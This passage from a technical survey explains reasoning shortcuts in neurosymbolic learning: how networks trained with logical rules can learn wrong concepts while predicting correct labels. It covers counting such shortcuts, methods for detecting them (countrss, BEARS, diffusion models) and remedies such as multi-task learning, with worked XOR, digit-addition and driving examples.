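where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the network could learn, and $\mathbb{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The final 1 removes the correct map, $\alpha(g) = g$, from the count.

The formula assumes that the image fully determines the concepts, that the label depends on the image only through the concepts, and that the rules give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. It covers *deterministic* shortcuts, which map each combination to a single other combination.

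If the network can learn any map and the data contain every combination, each combination can be mapped to any combination with the same label. A label shared by $M$ combinations therefore contributes a factor of $M^M$ to the number of valid maps. In the driving task, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 valid maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

XOR ("exclusive or"), for example, returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) share the label 0, so a valid map can send each of them to either one. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which share the label 1. This gives 2² × 2² = 16 valid maps out of 4⁴ = 256. One is the intended map and the other 15 are shortcuts. Three of the shortcuts only swap combinations, while the other 12 merge different combinations.

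There are far fewer shortcuts if both bits pass through the same network, one at a time. The network can then compute only four functions: leave the bit alone, flip it, always return 0, or always return 1. The two constant functions fail because they make every pair look equal. Flipping is the only shortcut left, and it works because two bits that differ still differ after both are flipped.

Reading the inputs separately doesn't always help this much. Suppose the training data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, an example from Marconato and colleagues. There are 10 ways to read a 4 and a 5 so that they add up to 9, and 6 ways to read a 3 and a 2 so that they add up to 5. The two sums share no digits, so these choices combine freely into 60 assignments, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. In 36 of the 60 assignments, the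 four digits get four different values, so a network can tell all the digits apart and still misread them.

Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data eliminates all 59. The sum 5 + 5 determines the reading of 5 and therefore of 4. The sum 5 + 3 then determines the reading of 3 and therefore of 2.

The following table gives the number of valid maps, including the correct one. Except in the third row, the data contain every combination:

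| Task | Network receives all inputs at once | One network reads each input separately |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 1 |
| Only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 | 60 |
| All sums of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |

With three bits, the flip is no longer valid, because changing all three bits turns an even number of ones into an odd number and vice versa. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that DeepProbLog, trained on the three-bit task without any remedy, learned wrong concepts that were consistent with the rule.

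*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura et al., 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In its example with the digits 0 to 3, swapping 1 and 2 violates no constraint. Checking for such swaps can miss shortcuts, because the three-image task allows no swap of two digits, yet labelling every image 0 still satisfies its constraints.

That task also shows that having few shortcuts does not guarantee a low risk of learning one. It has only one shortcut, but a network can learn it simply by ignoring its input.

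### What unlimited data can settle

The driving example is an instance of a general theorem. If two different descriptions of the concepts lead to the same label, and the network can represent any function, then the correct concept extractor is not the only one that fits the data perfectly, even with infinite data. Marconato and colleagues prove this by constructing an alternative extractor. For every image that fits one description, they change the network's output to the other description, which leaves every label correct.

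The theorem applies unless each label corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts. For example, if the label were 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), with each concept equal to 0 or 1, the four kinds of scene would have four different labels, and learning the labels would require learning the concepts. But such labels are concept labels in another form, and people use rules in training largely because they don't have concept labels.

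Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that the loss on the labels can be 0 while the loss on the concepts grows without limit, because the network can give the correct concepts a probability arbitrarily close to 0. Marconato and colleagues restate this theorem.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a positive result. Under the three assumptions of the counting formula, if the count is zero and the system meets a condition called *extremality*, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the correct concepts.

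Extremality requires that no label reaches full probability or truth when a network divides its probability between two combinations of concepts that lead with certainty to different labels. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If its network gives the digits (0, 1) a probability of 0.3 and (0, 2) a probability of 0.7, the sum 1 has probability 0.3 and the sum 2 has probability 0.7. Without extremality, a network that divides its probability in this way might fit the labels perfectly, and a count of deterministic maps would not include it.

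For systems based on truth degrees, whether extremality holds depends on the operators. Marconato and colleagues state that it holds if the operators come from *t-norms*, a general class of fuzzy conjunctions. That seems too broad, because the class includes the Łukasiewicz operators. Suppose a car must stop for a red light, a pedestrian or a stop sign, and the network assigns 40% to "all three" and 60% to "none". Each concept then has the value 0.4. As in the earlier example with three atoms, the Łukasiewicz "or" makes "stop" fully true, even though the more probable description is "none", which gives no reason to stop. The product version returns 0.784, which satisfies the condition.

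Badreddine and colleagues use generalised means for quantifiers, and these are not t-norms. In the earlier example with two objects and the concept "cat", the generalised means gave higher satisfaction for an intermediate value than for the correct one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual configuration of Logic Tensor Networks, even for a task with no deterministic shortcuts.

### Why full digit addition recovers the digits

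These theorems describe models that fit unlimited data perfectly. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, ask what a low but nonzero error on the labels implies about the concepts. They consider $M$ inputs that all pass through the same classifier, and assume that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that some available classifier fits the labels perfectly, and that the set of available classifiers has limited complexity (a finite Natarajan dimension).

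Their condition is *M-unambiguity*, which means that $M$ copies of one concept never have the same label as $M$ copies of a different one. Addition satisfies it, because two 3s make 6 and no other pair of equal digits does. XOR of two bits violates it, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. If the condition holds, then as the share of wrong labels $R_Y$ approaches 0, the share of wrong concepts $R_C$ satisfies

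$$R_C \le O\left(R_Y^{1/M}\right).$$

The root is easiest to explain with two digits. Suppose a share $e$ of all images show a 3 that the network classifies as a 5. Because the images are drawn independently, a share $e^2$ of pairs contain two such images, and for these pairs the network outputs 10 instead of 6. The share of wrong sums is therefore at least $e^2$, so $e$ is at most the square root of that share.

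If the condition fails, a classifier can predict every label correctly and still get every concept wrong. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) restates this as an existence claim, that this happens for some data distribution and some classifier. The claim does not imply that training on XOR always produces such a classifier.

For sums, Wang and colleagues prove a stronger bound, in which $R_C$ shrinks in proportion to $R_Y$. A sum always changes if the network misreads exactly one of the two digits, and with independent draws this happens in a share $2R_C(1 - R_C)$ of the pairs. So

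$$R_Y \ge 2R_C(1 - R_C).$$

The network of Badreddine and colleagues got 98.04% of the sums right, so $R_Y = 0.0196$. By the inequality, it misreads either at most about 1% of the digits or at least about 99%. With XOR, the second case can occur, because it includes the network that flips every bit.

A network can't get nearly all sums of two digit images right while misreading most of the digits. When both images show the same digit and the network misreads both, the sum is right only if one reading is too low and the other is too high by the same amount, which happens at most half the time. If all digits are equally common, about a tenth of pairs show equal digits, so a network that misread nearly everything would get at least about 5% of all sums wrong. A sum accuracy of 98.04% on random pairs therefore implies that the network reads at least about 99% of the digits correctly. This argument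 doesn't need the assumption, made in the earlier estimate of 99%, that errors never cancel out.

Processing images separately can prevent shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023. They trained three systems on digit addition, using data that contained every pair of digits, and collected 30 nearly optimal models of each. Without a requirement to process each digit separately, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the models with a semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut, but none did with that requirement. This agrees with the last row of the table above, where the number of valid maps drops from about 10⁷⁸ to 1.

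The independence of the draws also matters. Another experiment by the same researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An even digit then never appears next to an odd one, so the theorem doesn't apply. A sum such as 12 can come from two even digits or two odd ones, and the network can swap the two groups. All the systems read the digits separately, but the Logic Tensor Networks reached an F1 score of 98.1% on the sums and only 0.3% on the digits. The models with a semantic loss scored 99.3% and 0.2%, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1% and 0.1%.

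### Why the choice of logic makes little difference

Switching from truth degrees to probabilities, or the reverse, cannot avoid deterministic shortcuts, because all these systems agree with ordinary logic when every concept is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a network predicts a red light with certainty whenever there is a pedestrian. The rule then gives "stop", which is the correct label. DeepProbLog gives that label a probability of 1, the semantic loss is 0, and the product connectives give the rule a truth degree of 1. In abductive learning, the network's prediction already fits the label, so the reasoner changes nothing.

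With generalised means, "there exists" gets a truth degree of only $(1/k)^{1/p}$ when one pair of digits among $k$ candidates is fully true. This value is the same whichever pair is true, so reading a 3 and an 8 as a 4 and a 7 scores exactly as well as reading them correctly.

The systems can still differ in how often they learn a shortcut, because their gradients differ during training. They can also differ in *non-deterministic* shortcuts, where the network splits its probability between several wrong answers. In probabilistic systems, any mixture of deterministic solutions also predicts the labels perfectly, if the network can represent the mixture. Two deterministic solutions can therefore produce infinitely many others, at least in principle.

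Real driving data show a similar pattern, though less cleanly. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. With labels for the actions only, it reached an F1 score of 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. When they instead trained the concept extractor on concept labels and then froze it, the scores were 64.8% and 60.3%. The first model was better at predicting actions despite being much worse at predicting concepts. Since 71.4% is far from a perfect fit, some of its concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes. But for certain actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, as one would expect from a shortcut.

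### Learning the rules as well

So far the rules have been fixed and correct. Some systems have to learn the rules along with the concepts, so they lack the main source of information about what the symbols mean.

SATNet, a differentiable logic solver, seemed to learn Sudoku from pictures of puzzles without being given the rules or labels for the digits in the pictures. Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, inspected the code and found that digit labels had leaked into training. In effect, SATNet first trained a digit classifier on these labels and then learned Sudoku from the classifier's output. Without the leak, it solved none of the test puzzles. Its results on Sudoku with symbols as input were unaffected, so it could learn the rules once the grounding was supplied.

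The case shows how easily good final results can hide where the grounding came from, although a score of 0% is not itself a reasoning shortcut, since the answers were wrong as well. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) later restored full accuracy without leaked labels by first training the perception network on the images alone. The rules of Sudoku cannot supply the names of the digits, because they treat all nine alike. At best, they can help sort the images into nine groups, which can be named in 9! = 362,880 ways.

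Bortolotti and colleagues extend the theory to models that learn both the concepts and the rules. In a *joint reasoning shortcut*, the model predicts the right labels even though the concepts, the rules or both are wrong. For XOR, 16 maps are valid if the rule is fixed. If the model can also choose which of the four combinations get the label 0 and which get 1, 168 pairs of a map and a rule are valid. Some of these pairs are harmless because they only rename the concepts and change the rule to match, which gives an equivalent model.

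Other unintended groundings fail when the data change. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the model must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could code even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is not a possible answer.

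Bortolotti and colleagues derive conditions under which both the concepts and the rules are identifiable. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without leading the model to the right rules.

### What shortcuts harm and what they leave intact

Marconato and colleagues largely accept that a model whose symbols have unintended meanings can still do its job if the application needs only accurate labels that comply with the rules. A postal service that wants the sum of two digits need not care which symbol the network assigns to each one. The leaf classifier described earlier is a realistic case, since it identified most species correctly even though its judgements about margins and shapes were doubtful.

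But the reply depends on new data resembling the training data. A network that learned from 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 to read every 5 as a 6 will get both sums right, but it will get 12 for 5 + 5. Compliance is also a weaker property than it sounds, since the ambulance that drives towards a pedestrian obeys its rule, given the concepts it receives.

Shortcuts do real damage to three uses of the concepts, all of which are common reasons for choosing a neurosymbolic system in the first place:

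- *Reuse.* Besides the ambulance, Marconato and colleagues describe a car that later has to learn a new rule about stop signs. If its "red light" already includes pedestrians, further training may add stop signs to the same mixture.
- *Explanation.* When the car stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light as the reason. The decision is right and the logical step is valid, but the explanation describes something that isn't there, and anyone who investigates a complaint about the car would be misled.
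- *Verification.* Suppose an engineer uses the learned concept to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian. With a "pedestrian" output that is always 0, the proof would be correct but vacuous, and would provide no assurance about people on the road.

Some shortcuts matter more than others, even for these uses. Marconato and colleagues note that mistaking red lights for pedestrians is often worse than confusing red lights with stop signs. The count of shortcuts weights both equally, so it measures danger poorly.

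### Is there one correct set of concepts?

Every theorem in this section compares the learned concepts with true ones, assuming that both take values in the same set. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Marconato and colleagues call the case where the two sets differ "so far unexplored".

For handwritten digits, the assumption is harmless, since nearly everyone agrees on what a 7 is. It is less clear whether "pedestrian" includes a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a person in a wheelchair or a worker climbing out of a manhole. Two careful designers could define the concept differently, and if both versions led to correct labels, at least one would have to count as a shortcut under the theory.

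The requirement that the image determines the concepts can also fail. If a parked van hides half the pavement, the best possible network should output a probability that someone is there, and the counting formula doesn't apply.

In practice, the "true" concepts are whatever annotators wrote down. In the driving data, the labels for many scenes marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and models trained on those labels learned to predict that they were absent. Low concept scores on such data are therefore partly due to the annotations. With the leaves, people hardly agreed about texture, so there was no standard for judging whether a learned texture was wrong.

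Harnad's distinction between *discrimination* and *identification* helps separate what depends on human conventions from what doesn't. A system discriminates if it gives different symbols to different things, and it identifies them if the symbols are the ones we mean. The XOR network that flips every bit discriminates perfectly. Its only fault is that its "0" is our "1", and swapping the two names would fix it. Renaming can't fix a network that labels every pedestrian as a red light, because it uses the same symbol for both.

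The objection therefore applies to borderline cases of a concept but not to central ones. People may disagree about whether the cyclist is a pedestrian, but any definition that someone would want in an ambulance would include a person crossing the road and exclude a red light. One can judge a grounding by whether it preserves the distinctions that its intended uses require, without settling every borderline case. The judgment then depends on the use, so the same concept extractor can be good enough for the car and unacceptable for the ambulance.

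## Checking whether a learned predicate means what its name says

Marconato and colleagues warn that a network may use a reasoning shortcut even if it predicts test labels accurately. Other evidence can come from the task, labelled concepts, or more networks trained on the same data. The task is the natural place to start because one can examine it before training any network.

### Counting the valid maps before training

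In the previous section, we counted the maps from true concepts to learned ones that keep every training label correct. Most tasks have too many possible maps to try one by one. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced *countrss*, a tool that writes the conditions a map must meet as one logical formula and passes it to a *model counter*, a program that counts a formula's solutions.

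Each variable in the formula stands for one possible link, such as "a true 0 in the first position becomes a learned 1 in the second". The formula requires every true value to become exactly one learned value. For each combination of concepts in the training data, it also requires the learned values to give the correct label under the rules. Each solution is then one valid map. The correct map is always a solution, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts of the kind counted.

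These are the totals for two rules about three bits:

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One combination with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One combination with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

The totals can be reproduced by hand if each learned bit depends on a different true bit. Three bits can be ordered in six ways, so with complete data AND allows six maps. XOR also allows flips of any two bits, which gives four choices (no flips, or one of three pairs) and 6 × 4 = 24 maps. With a single AND example labelled 1, each learned bit only has to be 1 for that example. Two of the four functions of one bit do this, so there are 6 × 2³ = 48 maps.

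The total therefore depends on which maps are allowed. For XOR of three bits with complete data, the restriction just described gives 24, compared with the earlier totals of 65,536 for any map and 1 for a network that reads each bit separately. In the driving task, the restriction reduces the 27 valid maps to two, the correct one and one that swaps the two concepts. This excludes the map in which the "red light" output means "red light or pedestrian", which a network that receives the whole dashcam image could easily learn, so the count is reliable only if the restriction fits the network. *countrss* also relies on the same assumptions about images, concepts and labels as the counting formula.

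### Certifying that no shortcut exists

If the question is only whether any shortcut exists, there is no need to count them. Takemura and colleagues, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use *answer set programming*, a logic language in which the user describes candidate solutions and forbids some of them, and a solver lists the rest. Their procedure has four steps:

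1. Generate every way of assigning a concept name to each thing that the network must recognise, such as reading the digit 2 as "3".
2. Forbid the assignments that violate a training constraint, such as "the readings of 2 and 4 add up to 6".
3. Check that the intended assignment meets all the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules or the data contain a mistake.
4. Forbid the intended assignment as well, and ask the solver for another.

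Any assignment that the solver returns is a shortcut. Because the search is exhaustive, a report that none exists is a proof.

The proof covers only one-to-one assignments, in which no two digits share a name. In the MNIST-Half task, the training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The procedure certifies that this task has no shortcuts under the one-to-one restriction, but the solver finds two when the restriction is removed. A network can label 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 respectively, or as 4, 1 and 2. Ordinary training does not prevent a network from giving two digits the same name, so the unrestricted search, which the software also supports, is safer.

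Takemura and colleagues ran both searches on eight benchmark tasks. The unrestricted search found shortcuts in all of them, and the restricted search found none in two. Each search took about half a second or less and was set to stop at 10,000 shortcuts. Four tasks reached that limit, and for those the researchers used only two to eight invented examples instead of the full training data. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so these tasks could have fewer than 10,000 on the full data, though a result of zero would still hold.

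### Concept labels and the confusion matrix

After training, the most direct check is to compare the network's concepts with labelled ones. A *confusion matrix* has a row for each true concept and a column for each predicted one. Suppose 100 test images each show a red light, a pedestrian or a green light. One network merges the first two concepts and another swaps them:

| True concept | Merging network: red / pedestrian / green | Swapping network: red / pedestrian / green |
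|---|---|---|
| Red light (40 images) | 40 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 40 / 0 |
| Pedestrian (40 images) | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| Green light (20 images) | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

If the rule is to stop for red lights and pedestrians, both networks get every label right. Concept accuracy is 60% for the merging network and 20% for the swapping one. Their F1 scores, averaged over the three concepts, are 0.56 and 0.33. The merging network scores higher on both measures, although renaming the outputs would repair only the swapping one.

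Bortolotti and colleagues define a further measure, *concept collapse*, as

$$1 - \frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of columns in the matrix and $p$ is the number of columns with at least one entry above zero. The merging network uses two of its three columns, so its collapse is 1/3. The swapping network uses all three and has a collapse of 0, as a perfect network would. Low collapse is therefore no evidence that the concepts are correct. In an experiment with XOR of four handwritten bits, DeepProbLog had a collapse of only 0.01 and a label accuracy of 99%, but it read just 51% of the bits correctly.

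Collapse is also sensitive to stray predictions. If the merging network returned "pedestrian" for just one of the 100 images, its collapse would fall from 1/3 to 0. The full matrix shows both kinds of error, so it is worth inspecting whenever there are few enough concepts to print it.

If an earlier search has listed the possible shortcuts, very few labels may be enough to tell which one the network learned. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, the digits 0 to 3 appear only in the sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Eight one-to-one readings of the digits fit these sums, and each gives a different pair of names to 0 and 1, so one labelled image of a 0 and one of a 1 would identify the network's reading, provided it makes no ordinary mistakes. Without such a list, we can draw conclusions only about the concepts and kinds of image that the labels cover.

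### Label scores and concept scores on rsbench

The benchmark suite that includes *countrss* is called *rsbench*. It has three groups of tasks, all with concept labels for testing:

- *Arithmetic:* MNIST-Half, the even–odd version of digit addition described earlier, and systems of equations with handwritten digits.
- *Logic:* random formulas about handwritten bits, patterns of coloured shapes inspired by Kandinsky's paintings, and three-dimensional scenes in which the system has to find two objects with the same shape and colour.
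- *Driving:* the dashcam collection BDD-OIA and a computer-generated counterpart, SDD-OIA, in which researchers can control what each scene contains.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of system on one task from each group. Each cell gives the F1 score for labels, then for concepts, averaged over ten runs:

| System | Even–odd addition | Kandinsky patterns | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
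| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

Both neurosymbolic systems scored much higher on labels than on concepts in every task. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept scores, but it received some concept labels in training, so the comparison is uneven. The last two systems have no concept outputs, so the researchers estimated the concepts by fitting linear classifiers to the networks' internal vectors. They caution that this method can misjudge what a network has learned.

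On the Kandinsky patterns, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 and DeepProbLog had 0.69. Logic Tensor Networks used the whole range of concepts but still got most of them wrong.

A further test on SDD-OIA replaced the car's rules with those for an ambulance in an emergency. The label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks, although the two methods had similar concept scores. The concept score is an average over 21 concepts, so it doesn't show whether the errors affect the concepts the new rules use.

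### Training several networks and comparing them

Without concept labels, one can train several networks on the same data and check whether they assign the same concepts to the same images. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on the XOR of two handwritten bits. All 20 solved the task, but 11 read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Concept accuracy averaged 45%, even though each network was almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

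When two networks contradict each other about an image, at least one is wrong. If they do so systematically while predicting the labels equally well, the labels do not determine what the concept means. Agreement between networks is only weak evidence that they have learned the intended meaning. If each new XOR network had an 11 in 20 chance of learning the flip, five of them would all agree about 7% of the time, and they would more often be all wrong than all right. When training strongly favours one shortcut, wrong networks normally agree with each other.

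Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore train the networks to disagree. BEARS adds networks to a group one at a time. The network with number $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1 \,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big).$$

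The first term rewards correct labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's concept probabilities are from the group's average. The third is the entropy, which is higher when a network spreads its probability over more combinations. The designer chooses the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

Suppose the first network classifies every pedestrian as a red light. If a second network does the same with equal certainty, the divergence is 0. If it instead classifies both pedestrians and red lights as pedestrians, the divergence for those images is log 2, or about 0.69, and the car still stops when it should. Averaging the two networks' predictions for those images gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. Both networks still recognise green lights, so the averaged prediction for green lights remains certain.

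The researchers measured the result with the *expected calibration error*. This sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, predictions made with 90% confidence that are right 60% of the time have a gap of 30 percentage points. The following are calibration errors for concepts on MNIST-Half:

| System | Single network | Standard ensemble | BEARS |
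|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Semantic loss | 71% | 64% | 38% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70% | 69% | 36% |

The standard ensemble also averages several networks, but it doesn't use the rules to make them differ. It barely helped Logic Tensor Networks. Confidence in the label predictions didn't reveal the problem either, because the single networks' calibration error on labels was only 1 or 2%.

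BEARS was uncertain about every digit in MNIST-Half except 0, the only digit the researchers consider free of shortcuts in their setup. This suggests that BEARS does more than make every prediction less confident. On BDD-OIA, it lowered DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts from 84% to 58%.

In theory, covering every valid map could take one network per map. The experiments used five to ten networks, and training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. BEARS's uncertainty can also guide annotation. On the Kandinsky patterns, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects BEARS was least certain about, and concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. When objects were chosen at random or by a single network's uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

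### Why independent outputs cannot express "one or the other"

A single network can't represent this uncertainty in most neurosymbolic systems, because they compute a separate probability for each concept and multiply them as if the concepts were independent given the image. If such a network returns 0.5 for a red light and 0.5 for a pedestrian, the probability of neither is 0.25, so "stop" has a probability of 0.75. The average of the two BEARS networks also gives each concept 0.5, but it gives "stop" a probability of 1, because each network always predicts a red light, a pedestrian, or both.

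The single network can give "stop" a probability of 1 only if it is certain of at least one of the two concepts. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. With independent outputs, a rule has probability 1 only if the concepts whose values are certain are enough to make the rule true. Training with the semantic loss therefore pushes the network towards certainties that the data may not support.

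XOR rules out uncertainty about either bit. If the two bits have probabilities $p$ and $q$ of being 1, the probability that they differ is $p + q - 2pq$. This equals 1 only when one of $p$ and $q$ is 1 and the other is 0, so the network has to settle on one of the two readings.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that the 2024 results depend on a non-standard semantic loss that leaves out negative examples. In their experiments, independence helped learning by keeping the network from putting all its probability on one of several acceptable answers. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that those experiments used a task without shortcuts. The task's label is 0 only when both digits are 1, so the network can learn to recognise a 1 from those pairs and then a 0 from the mixed pairs.

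They tested both tasks with networks that can represent dependent concepts. A *joint* network has one output for each combination, and an *autoregressive* network predicts the second digit after taking the first into account. The "uniform" loss trains a network to give equal probability to every combination that fits the label. All five versions in the table predicted more than 99% of the labels correctly:

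| Network and loss | XOR: calibration error for concepts | Task without shortcuts: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 55% | 99.9% |
| Joint, semantic loss | 45% | 69.3% |
| Joint, uniform loss | 7% | 75.7% |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 55% | 99.9% |
| Autoregressive, uniform loss | 10% | 88.8% |

Independent outputs work very well when the labels determine the concepts, but they hide any ambiguity the labels leave. A more flexible network is not enough to reveal that ambiguity, since the autoregressive network with the semantic loss was as overconfident as the independent one. No version did best on both tasks, which is another reason to look for shortcuts before choosing a network.

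### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts with a *masked diffusion model*, which fills in hidden values step by step. All concepts start out hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden ones, reveals some of them, and uses the revealed values in its next predictions. For two XOR digits that differ, it might first reveal 0 or 1 for the left digit with equal probability, and then give the right digit the opposite value with certainty. The predictions within each step are independent, so existing methods for reasoning with independent concepts still apply, but over several steps the model can split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

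True concepts are not available during training, so the method samples combinations of concepts that at least approximately fit the label. It hides part of each combination and trains the network to restore it. A second loss term rewards correct labels, and a third rewards spreading probability over different combinations. To predict a label, the method samples several combinations, applies the rules to each and takes the most common result.

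The researchers tried two versions of the third term. One spreads probability over concepts in general, and the other only over combinations that fit the label. Each cell gives concept accuracy, then calibration error for concepts:

| System | MNIST-Half | Even–odd addition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8% / 69.4% | 0.4% / 81.0% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.3% / 36.8% | 0.5% / 28.8% |
| Diffusion, general spread | 79.4% / 37.9% | 0.4% / 20.9% |
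| Diffusion, spread within the label | 71.2% / 4.6% | 20.3% / 2.6% |

In the last cell, the network still got about four in five concepts wrong, but it was well calibrated because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy. On digit pairs that did not occur in training, this version's calibration error rose to about 11% for both tasks.

On BDD-OIA, the diffusion model had no clear advantage over BEARS. Its F1 score was slightly higher for actions (61.7% against 60.8%) and slightly lower for concepts (18.5% against 19.3%), and its calibration error was higher (18.9% against 16.0%). DeepProbLog's calibration error in this comparison was 38.9%, far below the 84% in the BEARS paper, so figures from the two papers should not be combined.

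Computing a calibration error requires concept labels, which these benchmarks provide. On a new task without concept labels, a reported 50% for "pedestrian" is a reason to label some images, but nobody can check whether 50% is accurate until those labels exist.

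## Correcting a wrong grounding

A confusion matrix or a search for shortcuts can show that a learned concept is wrong or ambiguous, but correcting it means changing how the network learns. Marconato and colleagues sort the remedies by whether they change the rules, the data, the training objective or the network's architecture.

### Adding tasks, rules and examples

Two concepts become easier to separate when they have different consequences. In the driving example, 27 maps from true concepts to learned ones fit the car's decisions. Suppose the same network also learns from the decisions of an ambulance in an emergency, which stops only for pedestrians. Both vehicles go when the road is empty, and only the car stops when there is a red light but no pedestrian. Only the two scenes with a pedestrian still share their labels, so 2² = 4 maps remain. All four get *Pedestrian* right. They differ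 only in whether they indicate a red light when there is also a pedestrian, which doesn't affect either vehicle's decision.

Training on several tasks at once is called *multi-task learning*. Marconato and colleagues prove that it has the same effect on the count as joining the rules of all the tasks with "and". It requires labels for each additional task.

Adding a rule to the existing task requires no new labels. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light is never both red and green. A network that outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears breaks this rule in scenes with a pedestrian and a green light. But the rule helps only if the green-light output is reliable. Otherwise, a network that receives the whole image could switch off "green light" whenever a pedestrian appears, which satisfies the new rule and still gives the right decision.

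Nobody can usefully edit the rules of addition, but one can add tasks and examples. The two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 left 60 ways to read the four digits. The following counts again assume that the network reads each digit separately and consistently:

| Training information | Readings left |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums, and the extra example 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
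| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums and products, and the extra example 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 |

The sums and products of the two original pairs leave four possible readings, although Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that only the correct one is left. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, the solutions of $t^2 - 9t + 20 = 0$, but the equation doesn't determine which image shows which. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 therefore gets both labels right. The same holds for 2 and 3, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 readings.

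The example 4 + 2 = 6 removes this ambiguity because it links the two pairs. The products limit the readings of a 4 to 4 or 5, and those of a 2 to 2 or 3. Of the four combinations, only 4 and 2 add to 6. Without the products, the extra example still leaves six readings, from 1 + 5 to 6 + 0. Each gives the digit 4 a different value, so reliable labels for the 4s would then determine all four digits.

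In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues used three pairs that were already linked: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Here the sums leave two readings, and adding the products leaves only the correct one. These are the F1 scores for the digits, in percent:

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
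| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

With products only, the models trained with a semantic loss and the Logic Tensor Networks never classify a 2 correctly. This is because 2 appears in the data only next to 0, so the product is 0 whatever digit the network predicts for the 2.

### Labelling the concepts

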